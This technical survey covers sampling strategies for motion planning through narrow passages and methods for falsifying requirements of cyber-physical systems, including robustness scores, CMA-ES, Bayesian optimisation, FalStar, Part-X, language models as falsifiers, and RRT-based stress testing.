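Hsu and colleagues measured how much the choice of sampler matters. They separated the sampling measure, which determines where samples are dense, from the sampling source, which supplies the underlying numbers. They ran the same basic roadmap planner with every combination of two measures, uniform and Gaussian, and three sources. One source was an ordinary pseudo-random generator. The other two were deterministic sequences that spread points more evenly, namely the Halton sequence and a sequence designed to minimise discrepancy (a measure of unevenness).

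The table gives the speedup over uniform pseudo-random sampling when the corridor was 0.03 wide.

| Source | Uniform measure | Gaussian measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-random | 1.0 | 92 |
| Halton sequence | 1.4 | 23 |
| Discrepancy-optimal sequence | 4.0 | 92 |

Switching from uniform to Gaussian sampling made the planner 92 times faster. Spreading the samples more evenly made the planner only 1.4 to 4 times faster with uniform sampling and did not help with Gaussian sampling. The advantage of Gaussian over uniform sampling grew as the corridor narrowed.

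The exact speedups of the deterministic sequences deserve some caution. The times for the pseudo-random source are averages over 30 runs, but a deterministic sequence produces the same points every time, so its result depends on how those points happen to lie relative to the corridor. The results were similar overall on a more realistic problem, in which an arm with six degrees of freedom had to reach the underside of a car through the space between the supports of a lift. The Gaussian measure was 33 to 42 times faster than uniform pseudo-random sampling, whichever source supplied the numbers. Compared with the same baseline, the Halton sequence with the uniform measure was 3.9 times faster and the discrepancy-optimal sequence was slightly slower.

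Hsu and colleagues also increased the number of dimensions from three to eight by adding links to a planar robot. With uniform sampling, the Halton sequence was slightly faster than pseudo-random numbers up to six dimensions and slower beyond that. The running time of the discrepancy-optimal sequence rose fastest. Running times with the Gaussian measure rose only moderately, so its advantage grew.

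### The case for deterministic sampling

LaValle, Branicky and Lindemann made the case for deterministic sequences in a 2004 study of grid search and roadmaps. Random samples leave gaps and form clusters by chance, while a deterministic set can keep its largest gap small. The size of that gap is called dispersion, and a small enough dispersion guarantees that a roadmap will find a path. Suppose a path has clearance $c$, meaning that a ball of radius $c$ around every point of the path is free. If every point in the space is within slightly less than $c$ of a sample, a roadmap that joins samples up to about $2c$ apart will find some path. Uniform random sampling needs more points to reach the same dispersion.

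In *Effective Sampling for Robot Motion Planning Through the Lens of Lattices*, Panasoff and Solovey (2025) strengthened this case by placing samples on a lattice, a regular pattern that generalises the hexagonal grid to higher dimensions and covers space with little overlap. For the same guarantee, the best earlier grid gives each roadmap node about 1.6 times as many neighbors to consider in six dimensions, and about four times as many in twelve. On complex planning problems, they report that their method runs at least ten times faster than earlier deterministic methods and uniform random sampling.

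A tenfold speedup is much larger than the one Hsu and colleagues got from their sequences, so the choice of source can matter more than they concluded. Part of the gain comes from the lattice's regular pattern, which lets a planner find a sample's neighbors without searching for them. The experiments compared lattices with each other and with uniform random samples, but not with samplers that concentrate on boundaries or gaps. They therefore don't contradict Hsu and colleagues' other finding, that sampling the right places helps even more.

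### How many samples a given clearance requires

However evenly a planner spreads its samples, small clearances are expensive. Tsao, Solovey and Pavone (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Probabilistic Roadmaps via ε-nets*, calculated how many samples a roadmap needs if it has to solve every problem that has a path with clearance $c$. They scaled the configuration space to a cube of side 1 in $d$ dimensions. For small $c$, the number of samples must be at least about

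$$1.17\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2\pi e}}\cdot\frac{1}{c}\right)^{d}.$$

Halving the clearance multiplies this minimum by about $2^d$, or 64 in six dimensions. They also constructed sample sets that are guaranteed to be large enough. The table gives the minimum and the size of these sets for cases where a path of any length is acceptable.

| Clearance | Dimensions | Samples needed at least | Samples that are sufficient |
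|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 82 | 20,411 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 4,313 | 6.4 million |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2,983 | 410,000 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 786,000 | 567 million |

A five-dimensional maze with passages 0.01 wide (a clearance of 0.005) requires at least 9.2 billion samples. Tsao and colleagues point out that a graph this large would not fit in a modern computer's memory.

The proof shows what kind of limit this is. If there are too few samples, some ball of radius $2c$ contains none of them. We can then construct a planning problem inside that ball. The start and the goal lie on opposite sides of a tiny obstacle at the center, and a thin shell closes off the ball from all the samples. The robot can easily go around the obstacle, but the roadmap has no node there. (The final bound uses ring-shaped regions, which pack more tightly than balls.)

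The bound is for the worst case, with obstacles placed where there are no samples. A particular maze with the same clearance may be far easier. The bound also assumes that the planner fixes its samples before it knows anything about the obstacles, as with a grid, a lattice or uniform random draws. A planner that uses earlier collision checks to choose new samples may need far fewer samples when those checks are informative.

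If a roadmap built from the sufficient number of samples contains no path, then no path with clearance $c$ exists. With fewer samples, a failed search doesn't rule out such a path.

### How many directions are tight

A passage's clearance measures its narrowest direction, and its volume determines how often a uniform sample lands in it, but neither shows how many directions are tight. *On the Power of Manifold Samples in Exploring Configuration Spaces* (Salzman, Hemmer and Halperin, 2012) compares two passages through a three-dimensional configuration space. One is a tunnel with a cross-section of $w$ by $w$. The other, called a flume, is a flat slot that is $w^2$ thick in one direction and wide in the other two. Both have a volume of about $w^2$, so they are equally hard to hit with uniform sampling. For $w=0.01$, hitting either one takes about 10,000 samples on average.

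A planner can exploit the difference between the flume and the tunnel by sampling whole lines instead of points. For each line, it fixes two coordinates at random and computes exactly which values of the third are free. Every line in the flume's thin direction crosses the flume. A line at right angles to the tunnel hits it only if the fixed coordinate in the tunnel's other thin direction falls within a range of 0.01, which takes 100 such lines on average.

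Salzman and colleagues define the k-clearance of a passage as the radius of the largest $k$-dimensional disc that can travel through it, turning as needed. For $k=3$ the disc is a ball, and k-clearance is the same as ordinary clearance. For $k=2$, the largest disc has a radius of about $\sqrt2\,w$ in the tunnel and larger than 1 in the flume.

Salzman and colleagues tested their planner, which samples slices of the configuration space, on a puzzle with two robots in a plane. A C-shaped robot had to enclose a square one, rotate around it and release it on the other side. Together the robots have six degrees of freedom. In the tightest version, the angle of the C-shaped robot had to match that of the square, and its horizontal position had to match its vertical position. The other four degrees of freedom were not tight. On the tightest version that all the planners solved, the slice-sampling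 planner was ten times faster than three roadmap planners. On tighter versions, the roadmap planners ran out of memory after 5,000 seconds, even though two of them concentrated their samples near obstacles.

Failure regions of equal volume may differ in the same way. If so, a tester who sweeps one parameter at a time would find some of them much sooner than others.

### Planners for tight spaces since 2023

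When Orthey and colleagues compared standard planners for their 2023 review, narrow passages were still a clear weakness. They set up six problems, from a small disk passing through a slit in a wall to a snake-like robot with ten degrees of freedom in a twisted pipe. Each planner had 100 attempts at each problem, with a time limit of at most 300 seconds. RRT-Connect, which grows one tree from the start and another from the goal, and TRRT had the best success rates. Both came close to 100% on only three problems, and no planner solved the twisted pipe. All planners ran with default settings, so tuning might have improved some results.

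By 2026, specialised planners could solve much tighter problems. Livnat, Bilevich and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Motion Planning for Tight Assemblies*, combined an RRT with a multi-resolution search. Their planner takes apart two rigid objects that fit closely together. In such problems the path usually runs along configurations where the objects touch or nearly touch, so the planner concentrates its samples there:

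1. Divide the six-dimensional configuration space into boxes.
2. At the center of each box, compute the distance between the two objects, counted as negative if they overlap.
3. Discard the box if that distance, ignoring its sign, is at least half the box's diagonal. The objects then can't be at the point of contact anywhere in the box.
4. Draw the RRT's samples only from the remaining boxes.
5. From time to time, cut the remaining boxes in half and repeat the test.

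The planner refines the boxes only when refinement has taken less than a tenth of the time spent growing the tree, so refinement adds little time on easy problems. The method needs a graded score because a distance measured at the center of a box can rule out the whole box, while a collision check there establishes nothing certain about the rest of it.

Livnat and colleagues tested 16 assemblies that require simultaneous shifting and turning, with ten runs each and a four-hour limit. A standard roadmap planner solved none of them, RRT-Connect succeeded in 12.5% of runs, and the new planner succeeded in every run, in three minutes on average. The team's previous planner, which could slide along surfaces in the same way but sampled uniformly, also solved every assembly but took 62 minutes. The new planner also computes distances faster, so better sampling explains only part of the difference.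 The results on Elk, a metal disentanglement puzzle with four narrow tunnels separated by open space, are stronger evidence for the sampling method. The previous planner could get through individual tunnels but never solved the puzzle, while the new one solved it every time, in 156 minutes on average.

*Scale-Invariant Sampling in Multi-Arm Bandit Motion Planning for Object Extraction* (Bayraktar, Orthey and Toussaint, 2026) addresses how to choose the sampling distance for a planner that removes objects such as bolts, pins and gears from tight holes. If the planner samples too far from the current position, almost every move ends in a collision, but if it samples too close, almost every move succeeds and the object barely moves. Each check provides little information in both cases, and provides the most when about half of the moves succeed.

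The planner therefore tries 64 moves at a given distance and adjusts the distance until between 10% and 50% of them succeed. It then computes the direction in which the successful moves are most spread out, which is usually the direction of the hole. From then on, it repeatedly chooses whether to sample forward along this direction, backward along it, or uniformly, favoring whichever option has recently worked best. In a test with a T-shaped bolt, uniform sampling achieved nothing until the bolt came free after about 85 steps. The planner then switched to uniform sampling.

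This planner succeeded in every run on eight extraction tasks, with ten runs per task and a limit of 100 seconds. On seven tasks, it was at least ten times faster than the next best planner, or than the time limit when no other planner succeeded in every run. The older samplers did much worse on some tasks. For a gear reducer, an RRT with Gaussian sampling succeeded in 50% of runs and one with the bridge test in 40%.

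These tasks are easier than the two-chamber problem because the object starts inside the narrow passage. The planner only has to find the way out, whereas a roadmap planner first has to find the corridor. Bayraktar and colleagues have also not yet tested the method on curved passages, or on screws and other objects that must turn as they come out. In a curved passage, the direction computed at the start would soon be wrong unless the planner's continual updates corrected it quickly enough.

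## Falsification with graded scores and multi-resolution inputs

The halving search in the four-dimensional example needed only about 64 tests because each test returned a graded score. Researchers who test control software have a standard way to compute such a score.

### From a requirement to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It joins simple inequalities with "not", "and", "or", "always" and "eventually", the last two over a stated time window. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tester sets the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325) over 50 seconds, and the simulator returns the speed, engine speed and gear. One requirement is that the speed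 must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds:

$$\psi=\text{always}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed}\le 120).$$

The robustness score $\rho$ follows from a rule for each part of the formula.

| Part of the requirement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 at time $t$ | 120 − speed at $t$ |
| not A | score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
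| always A | smallest score of A in the time window |
| eventually A | largest score of A in the time window |

For this requirement, $\rho$ is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds, so a car that never moved would score 120. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two runs without braking. Full throttle at the first three of seven evenly spaced control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in that window and a score of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a score of −0.21, which violates the requirement.

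### An evolutionary search: CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a common optimiser in falsification tools. It draws candidate inputs from a normal distribution and moves the distribution toward those with lower scores. The distribution has a center, a size and a shape. A covariance matrix $C$ describes the shape by recording which input variables tend to vary together.

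Suppose the throttle $u$ and brake $b$ stay constant during a run, and the car's highest speed is given by the invented formula $1.25u-0.2b$. The score is then $120-1.25u+0.2b$, but the optimiser isn't given this formula. The cloud starts at $u=50$, $b=100$, with standard deviations of 20 and 40 and no correlation. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw candidates from the cloud and run each one. Four draws might give these results:

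| Candidate | Throttle | Brake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 44.5 |
| B | 60 | 140 | 73 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 86 |
| D | 30 | 120 | 106.5 |

2. Keep the best half, A and B, and move the center to their weighted average. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the new center is $u=66.7$, $b=86.7$. The score at the center falls from 77.5 to 54.
3. Reshape the cloud. Measured in standard deviations, the steps from the old center were $y_A=(1,-1)$ and $y_B=(0.5,1)$. A simple update mixes them into the old matrix:

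$$C_{\text{new}}=0.7\,C+0.3\left(\tfrac23\,y_Ay_A^{\top}+\tfrac13\,y_By_B^{\top}\right).$$

   The throttle and brake now have a correlation of −0.16, so the next candidates will tend to combine more throttle with less brake.

4. Adjust the size. The cloud grows if recent moves of the center point the same way, and shrinks if they cancel out.

The full method draws more candidates and uses the center's past moves to reshape the cloud. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it needs no formula or gradient, but it assumes that the score falls from somewhere near the starting cloud toward a failure. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) describes it as a predominantly local method.

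### A surrogate search: Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and a standard deviation for every untested input. This uncertainty is small near earlier tests and grows with distance from them.

The next test is often the input with the largest expected improvement. If $f^*$ is the lowest score so far, and the model predicts a score of $m$ with standard deviation $s$, then

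$$\text{EI}=(f^*-m)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{f^*-m}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The first term rewards a low prediction and the second rewards uncertainty.

Suppose the brake is off and a tester has tried throttles of 20 and 80, with scores of 90 and 30. We set the model's overall standard deviation to 40 and the correlation between two scores to $e^{-5d^2}$, where $d$ is the difference in throttle divided by 100. We then compare two candidates for the next test.

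| Throttle | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 22 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 32 | 24 | 8.6 |

The optimiser tests full throttle next, even though the model predicts a slightly worse score there than the 30 already found. It then adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

This method assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores, and that the score varies at about the same rate everywhere. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) adds that such methods scale poorly with the number of input parameters. Refitting the model also takes time, so the method is useful mainly when simulations are slow.

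### Gears and mismatched scales

Both optimisers depend on differences between scores, but some requirements produce almost none. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) includes the requirement that a car's speed must exceed 40 whenever it is in fourth gear. The score is infinite until a run reaches fourth gear, then drops to a finite value. CMA-ES found a violation in only 6 of 50 trials, compared with all 50 for the equivalent requirement on third gear, which is easier to reach by chance.

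A requirement's score can also be computed from the gear number, which takes only the values 1 to 4, so the score is constant over large regions of the input space. Ernst and Fejlek report that on one such requirement, CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because neighboring inputs had identical scores.

Combining quantities on different scales causes trouble because "and" keeps only the smaller score. If the speed part of a requirement has a margin of 30 and the engine part has a margin of 1,500 revolutions per minute, the combined score is 30. Reducing the engine margin to 100 brings the system closer to a violation, but the score stays at 30. With "or", the combined score is the larger margin, so changes in the smaller one can go unnoticed.

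Ernst and Fejlek show how much this matters. They started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs on a requirement about engine speed alone, and 12 runs found a violation within 2,500 simulations. They then added a second requirement, about the car's speed, and searched for a violation of the two combined with "and". Any input that violated the first requirement also violated the combination, but no run found one.

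One remedy is to divide each quantity by its range, though Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the range in advance. They also describe a method that scores each quantity separately and uses a multi-armed bandit, a rule that favors options with good past results, to choose which score to lower next. This helps with mismatched scales, but a flat score still gives the bandit no information.

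### FalStar: extreme values first

Ernst and colleagues' tool, FalStar, relies less on the score. It tries coarse inputs first, on the assumption that simple inputs, such as full throttle for a long time, often cause failures or need only small changes to do so.

For each input, level 0 contains the two ends of the range, level 1 the midpoint, level 2 the quarter points and level 3 the odd eighths. When there are several inputs, they share the level as a budget. With two inputs at level 2, for example, one can take a quarter point while the other stays at an extreme, or both can take the midpoint. FalStar builds an input signal out of constant segments and chooses the level of each segment at random, with weight

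$$w_l=2^{-l}\times(\text{share of level } l \text{ still available}).$$

For the transmission benchmark, Ernst and colleagues used six levels. The initial weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and dividing them by their sum gives the probabilities for the first segment of the first trial.

| Level | Settings for throttle and brake | Number | Chance of the level | Chance of each setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
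| 0 | both at an extreme | 4 | 50.8% | 12.7% |
| 1 | one at the midpoint, one at an extreme | 4 | 25.4% | 6.3% |
| 2 | one at a quarter point and one at an extreme, or both at the midpoint | 9 | 12.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | one at an odd eighth and one at an extreme, or one at a quarter point and one at the midpoint | 20 | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 and 5 | finer combinations | 140 | 4.8% | below 0.1% |

FalStar begins with full throttle and no brake 12.7% of the time. A uniform draw puts both inputs within 5% of their range from that setting only 0.25% of the time.

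Time also becomes finer with the level. A 30-second signal has segments of 15 seconds at the coarsest levels and 7.5 seconds at the finest. After picking a level, FalStar picks one of four rules at random, leaving out any that don't yet apply:

- take a segment it has not tried at this point in the signal;
- repeat any segment it has tried there;
- repeat the one with the lowest score so far;
- repeat the one whose later continuations reached the lowest score.

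The search thus builds a tree of signals that share their beginnings. If the signal so far guarantees a violation, the search ends. If it guarantees that the requirement holds, FalStar starts a new signal. The last segment of a signal always determines the outcome, so the search gradually uses up the coarse choices there and becomes more likely to try finer ones.

For each of seven requirements, the method found a violation in all 50 trials, within 300 simulations per trial. A requirement on a fuel controller took 3.9 simulations on average. Another took 86, because violating it meant bringing a car's speed between 50 and 60 and holding it there for 20 seconds, which needs finer control. Ernst and colleagues attribute the method's success to the large share of inputs that fail in many benchmark problems.

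A rare failure region may lack that property. Suppose a policy fails only when one input lies between 0.30 and 0.31 of its range. With six levels, the finest values are multiples of 1/32, and the two nearest this interval are 0.281 and 0.3125. FalStar would never test a failing value, while uniform sampling would find a failure in 1% of its draws. Two more levels would add 39/128 (about 0.305), but FalStar would have a very low probability of choosing it.

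### Part-X: sorting the input space into regions

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe a method that estimates how much of the input space could still fail, even when the search finds no failure. Like the planner for tight assemblies, it divides the space into boxes and refines only some of them:

1. Run an initial set of tests in each undecided box, spread by Latin hypercube sampling, and then choose more by expected improvement.
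2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each box.
3. Use the model to estimate a lower and an upper limit for the score across the box.
4. If the lower limit is above zero, classify the box as satisfying the requirement. If the upper limit is below zero, classify it as violating. Otherwise cut it in half along a randomly chosen dimension and return to step 1.
5. Give some further tests to boxes that already have a label, mostly where the model considers failure more likely, and reopen a box if its limits no longer support the label.

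The search ends when the tests run out, or when every box has a label or is too small to cut. Separate models allow the score to jump from one part of the space to another, such as when a car changes gear. Pedrielli and colleagues assume only that the score is smooth within pieces of the space. The search can still miss a failure region narrower than the spacing of the tests if the scores around it don't indicate that it is there.

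Part-X was tested on a simplified F-16 fighter jet with an automatic system meant to keep it from hitting the ground. The tester sets three starting angles, and the aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 seconds. The search was run 50 times for each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run.

At 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that failures fill 0.0687% of the space, close to the 0.0679% from uniform sampling with 250,000 simulations. At 2,338 feet, where the estimate was about five in a million, it found a failure in 35 of 50 runs, compared with 15 for uniform sampling. At 2,338.5 feet, it found none but estimated a failing volume of three in a million, with an interval that included zero. The lowest clearance in any run from this altitude was 0.06 feet, and the lowest clearance had risen by about 0.1 feet with each 0.1-foot increase in starting altitude. The aircraft therefore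 probably never crashes from 2,338.5 feet, which would mean Part-X overestimated the risk.

The estimate can be much more conservative if the tester counts every undecided box as a possible failure. On the Goldstein-Price function, a two-dimensional test problem, this gave a failing volume of 1.18, when the true value was about 0.30. The estimate from the Gaussian processes was 0.304.

Part-X also comes with a theoretical guarantee. The tester chooses how much wrongly classified volume to tolerate. For a box with $n$ tests, the method computes

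$$\eta=\frac{\ln(1/\pi)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n},$$

where $\pi$ is a probability taken from the box's model and $\alpha$ is a significance level. The probability that the volume wrongly labeled as satisfying stays within the tolerance is at least the product of $1-\eta$ over the boxes with that label. The full result also accounts for boxes that the search reopens.

This bound is weak with few tests. For $\pi=0.5$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 40 tests per box, $\eta$ is 0.30, and the product over ten boxes guarantees a probability of only 3%. With 1,000 tests per box, the guaranteed probability rises to 83%, but ten boxes then use 10,000 tests, twice the budget in the F-16 experiment. The formula also assumes independently drawn samples, while Part-X deliberately picks many of its tests. The accuracy of the F-16 estimates therefore depends on the accuracy of the Gaussian processes behind them. The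 method assumes deterministic outcomes, and Pedrielli and colleagues left noisy systems and higher dimensions to future work.

### Coverage inside neural controllers

The car and the F-16 in these tests have conventional controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) applied four existing falsification algorithms to systems with AI controllers and found several that the algorithms could not handle. One response is to examine the network's internals.

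*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes a falsifier of this kind called FalsifAI. It has two loops. One looks for input signals that produce new patterns of activity in the controller's neurons and queues the promising ones. The other starts from queued signals and tries to lower their robustness score. The coverage measure accounts for time because a controller acts continuously and its neurons may respond differently over the course of a run.

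Coverage can guide the search when the score is flat, but it helps only if failures come with unusual activity inside the network. Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Measuring coverage also requires access to the controller's internal signals. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) instead guides the search with a synthesized program that stands in for the AI controller.

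### Learning the system's equations

Kötz and colleagues replace the whole system with a learned model and search for failures there. Their method, FalConN, repeats this loop:

1. Run the real system once with an input that jumps at random between its two extremes.
2. Train a neural ODE on all the runs so far. This is a differential equation in which a neural network gives the rate of change.
3. Use symbolic regression, a search over formulas, to turn the network into a short explicit equation.
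4. Compute the input that minimises the robustness score for that equation.
5. Run this input on the real system. If it doesn't cause a violation, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

An explicit equation provides exact gradients, so an optimiser can adjust the entire input signal at once. The gradients also require a smooth score, and Kötz and colleagues therefore replace the minimum of several values with

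$$-\frac1k\ln\sum_i e^{-ka_i},\qquad k=2.$$

This smooth version is always below the true minimum, so a safe run can look like a violation. For example, two margins of 0.1 give −0.25. This is one reason the final check on the real system is essential.

FalConN was tested on a neural-network controller that holds a magnet in the air, with a limit of ten experiments per run. Under two requirements, the magnet must settle close to its target position within two seconds of straying from it. By changing the target rapidly, FalConN found violations of both in all ten runs, after an average of 3.0 and 2.4 experiments respectively. Uniform random sampling had needed 38.6 experiments for the first requirement. FalConN found violations of a third requirement, on how the magnet moves in its first three seconds, in six of ten runs.

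The method assumes that a few runs reveal the dynamics well enough to predict where the system will fail. It suits the magnet because the magnet's behavior is smooth. FalConN does not yet handle systems that switch between modes, such as a car changing gear. A gripper that makes and breaks contact with an object would probably be difficult for the same reason.

A learned model can also rule out parts of the search space. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) models the physical system with a neural network and computes bounds on the robustness score for groups of control-program branches. It discards groups that are certain to be safe and runs a falsifier on the rest. This certainty depends on an error bound for the network, which the tester has to supply.

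### Language models as falsifiers

Numerical optimisers do not use the meaning of their inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model for the search instead. Their prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their scores. For each test, it also lists output values over time and the critical time, the moment that determined the score. For the near miss at 119.6, the critical time is 20 seconds. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result is added to the prompt.

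With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, the method ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements against the best tools from a 2025 competition. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. The prompt's wording made a large difference for a smaller model, gpt-5-nano. Given only numbered inputs and scores, gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to push the car above 120, and it failed in one run of ten. It needed 1.4 when the prompt included the formula and words such as "throttle" and "speed".

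Some quick successes did not depend on what the inputs mean. On the magnet's third requirement, gpt-5-nano found a violation with its first simulation in all ten runs even when the prompt gave only numbered ranges, while uniform sampling never found one. A simple default probably happened to work, perhaps the middle or the end of each range, much as FalStar's corner values do. The benchmarks are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

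The language model did badly where input names gave little help. It never violated two of the gear requirements, whose scores stay on plateaus. Of the two settling requirements for the magnet, it violated one in one run of ten and the other in none. It had only 100 simulations per run, though, while the competition tools had 1,500. FalConN violated both requirements in every run with at most ten simulations. An engineer can guess that full throttle makes a car go fast, but input names give little indication of where a neural network will make a mistake.

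## Tree search and stress testing of closed-loop systems

FalStar and the numerical optimisers choose inputs and judge them mostly by the score of the run. A motion planner also records the states the simulation has reached and extends the search from those near unexplored states. It can do this without a score, which is useful when the robustness score is flat.

### An RRT whose goal is a failure

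When an RRT plans a motion, its nodes are robot configurations and a collision ends the move. To turn it into a tester, we let each node be a simulated state of the robot and its surroundings, and each edge a short disturbance. The goal is any state that violates the requirement, so a collision is now a success. One pass of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw a random target state.
2. Find the node nearest to it.
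3. Restore the simulation to that node's state.
4. Apply a random disturbance, such as a push, and let the policy run for a short time.
5. If the requirement no longer holds, stop. Otherwise add the new state to the tree.

The policy controls the robot throughout, so the tester can only nudge the simulation toward the target. If a walking robot recovers from every push within a tenth of a second, the tree will hardly grow toward states in which the robot is leaning.

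Researchers first used such trees on hybrid systems, whose continuous motion is interrupted by switches between modes, such as gear changes. *Sampling-based planning, control and verification of hybrid systems* (Branicky, Curtiss and colleagues, 2006) showed how to adapt RRTs from motion planning to control and verification. *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems* proposed RRTs because they cover the state space well. *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems* (Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, 2015) used the requirement's robustness score to help steer the tree.

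### Distances, disturbances and saved states

To find the nearest node, the tester needs a distance between states. *Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that it is unclear which distance to use when a state has many variables of different types and scales. Suppose one node has a car 10 m from the target position at the right speed, and another has it 1 m away but 9 m/s too fast. With speed in meters per second, the second node is slightly nearer, at 9.1 against 10, so its branch grows. With speed in kilometers per hour, the second node's distance rises to 32, so the first node's branch grows instead.

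One remedy, as with mismatched robustness scores, is to divide by the range. Ernst and Fejlek use the range of values seen so far. For purely discrete systems, Branicky and colleagues replaced distance with an estimate of the cost of getting from one state to another.

The tester also has to choose how to generate disturbances. Independent random inputs are the simplest choice, but they tend to cancel out. A car that steers at random every half second mostly wobbles along its lane and rarely makes a clean lane change.

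Each node in the search tree must hold everything needed to resume the run. In *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tuncali and Fainekos (2019) stored the state of the system, the internal state of the controllers and the simulation time. A node could also store past states and inputs, which matter if a sensor reports with a delay. If a learned policy uses a memory of earlier camera images, the node would need to store that memory too.

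### Other cars as disturbances

In Tuncali and Fainekos's tester, the disturbances are the movements of other cars around a simulated self-driving car. Each pass draws a short path and a speed for every car it controls. It then ranks the existing nodes by how far these cars are from the starts of their new paths, runs a short simulation from each of the best five, and keeps the result with the lowest cost:

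$$(1+s)\,(v^2+\tau^2).$$

Here $v$ is the relative speed at impact, $s$ is the share of the car's side that the impact covers, and $\tau$ is the shortest time to collision during the run, which is zero if the cars collide. For a near miss, $v$ and $s$ describe the collision that would have followed if nobody had changed course.

A glancing collision at 2 m/s over a quarter of the side scores $1.25\times4=5$, while a full-width collision at 10 m/s scores 200. The search favors the glancing collision because a small correction could have prevented it. Tuncali and Fainekos argue that these borderline cases are more useful to engineers than unavoidable collisions.

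The search always accepts a state with a lower cost. To escape dead ends, it sometimes accepts one with a higher cost, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. It also tends to reject states similar to those it has already visited, unless they lower the cost by more than 10%.

Tuncali and Fainekos compared this tree with an optimiser that adjusts a fixed number of waypoints. The car under test followed simple hand-written rules for braking and swerving. On an open road with two other cars, the optimiser did better, reaching a lower average objective value (12.5 against 17.7). In a second setup, three cars driving at constant speed separated the attacking car from the car under test. Each method had 100 runs of up to 30 minutes.

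| Result in 100 runs | Tree | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reached the tested car's lane | 28 | 5 |
| Tested car collided | 11 | 2 |

The optimiser usually drove the attacker straight toward its target and into one of the cars between them, because getting closer lowered the objective value even though reaching the target required a detour. The tree search avoided this problem more often, but it still failed to cause a collision in 89 runs.

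Once the optimiser found a way past the other cars, it refined the result better than the tree did. Its one low-speed collision had a cost of 0.004, while the tree never got below 4.9. Tuncali and Fainekos therefore suggest using the tree to find promising regions and the optimiser to finish the search. With the tree, the tester also doesn't have to decide in advance how complicated an attack can be. The optimiser would have needed between 8 and 68 parameters to describe the tree's best trajectories in the second setup.

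### The cost of replay

Ernst and Fejlek argue that RRTs are often poorly suited to black-box testing. Their first objection is the extra simulation that replay requires when the simulator has no reset.

Suppose a rollout lasts 30 seconds and each extension adds one second. If the search extends nodes from all times equally often, it replays 14.5 seconds on average to gain one new second. In an independent full-length run, all 30 simulated seconds are new. Some simulators also must compile the model before each run, which makes short extensions even less efficient.

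With reset, as in Tuncali and Fainekos's experiments, no replay is needed. But Ernst and Fejlek note that a short extension still reveals less than a whole new run. Motion planners take small steps because an obstacle may be close, which is practical because each step takes little computation. A tester often has no such obstacles to avoid and must simulate the policy for every step.

### How a tree can block itself

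Ernst and Fejlek's second objection holds even with reset. They illustrate it with an integrator, a system whose output $y$ changes at a rate equal to its input:

$$\dot y=u,\qquad -1\le u\le 1,\qquad y(0)=0,\qquad 0\le t\le 30.$$

The requirement is that if $y$ ever exceeds 6, it must stay above −6 for the whole run. An input violates this if it drives $y$ above 6 and below −6, in either order. Such an input is easy to construct by hand. With $u=1$ for 7 seconds and then $u=-1$ for 14, $y$ rises to 7 and falls to −7, 9 seconds before the run ends.

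An RRT for this problem grows in a plane with time on one axis and $y$ on the other. It soon has nodes throughout the wedge that the output can reach. A branch that has climbed to $y=7$ at 7 seconds must pass near $y=0$ at 14 seconds on its way down, but branches that stayed close to zero have already placed nodes there.

If the planner now draws a target at $y=-7$ and 21 seconds, the nearest node will probably belong to a branch that went down without ever rising, so the planner extends that branch. The branch that has been above 6 grows only when a target lands in the small gap beside its tip. With one-second steps, it needs at least 13 such extensions to get below −6. In ten runs by Ernst and Fejlek, an RRT never found a trajectory that went above 6 and then below −6.

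The tree records the output's current value but not its past values, so two nodes with $y=0$ at 14 seconds count as near-duplicates even if one has already met half of the condition for a failure. A tester could fix this example by adding a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when $y$ first exceeds 6, and treating nodes with different values of it as far apart. The area around $y=0$ would then still be empty for branches that have been above 6, so the planner would tend to extend the tree there. But the tester would have to work out such variables for every requirement, and each yes-or-no variable could double the space to explore.

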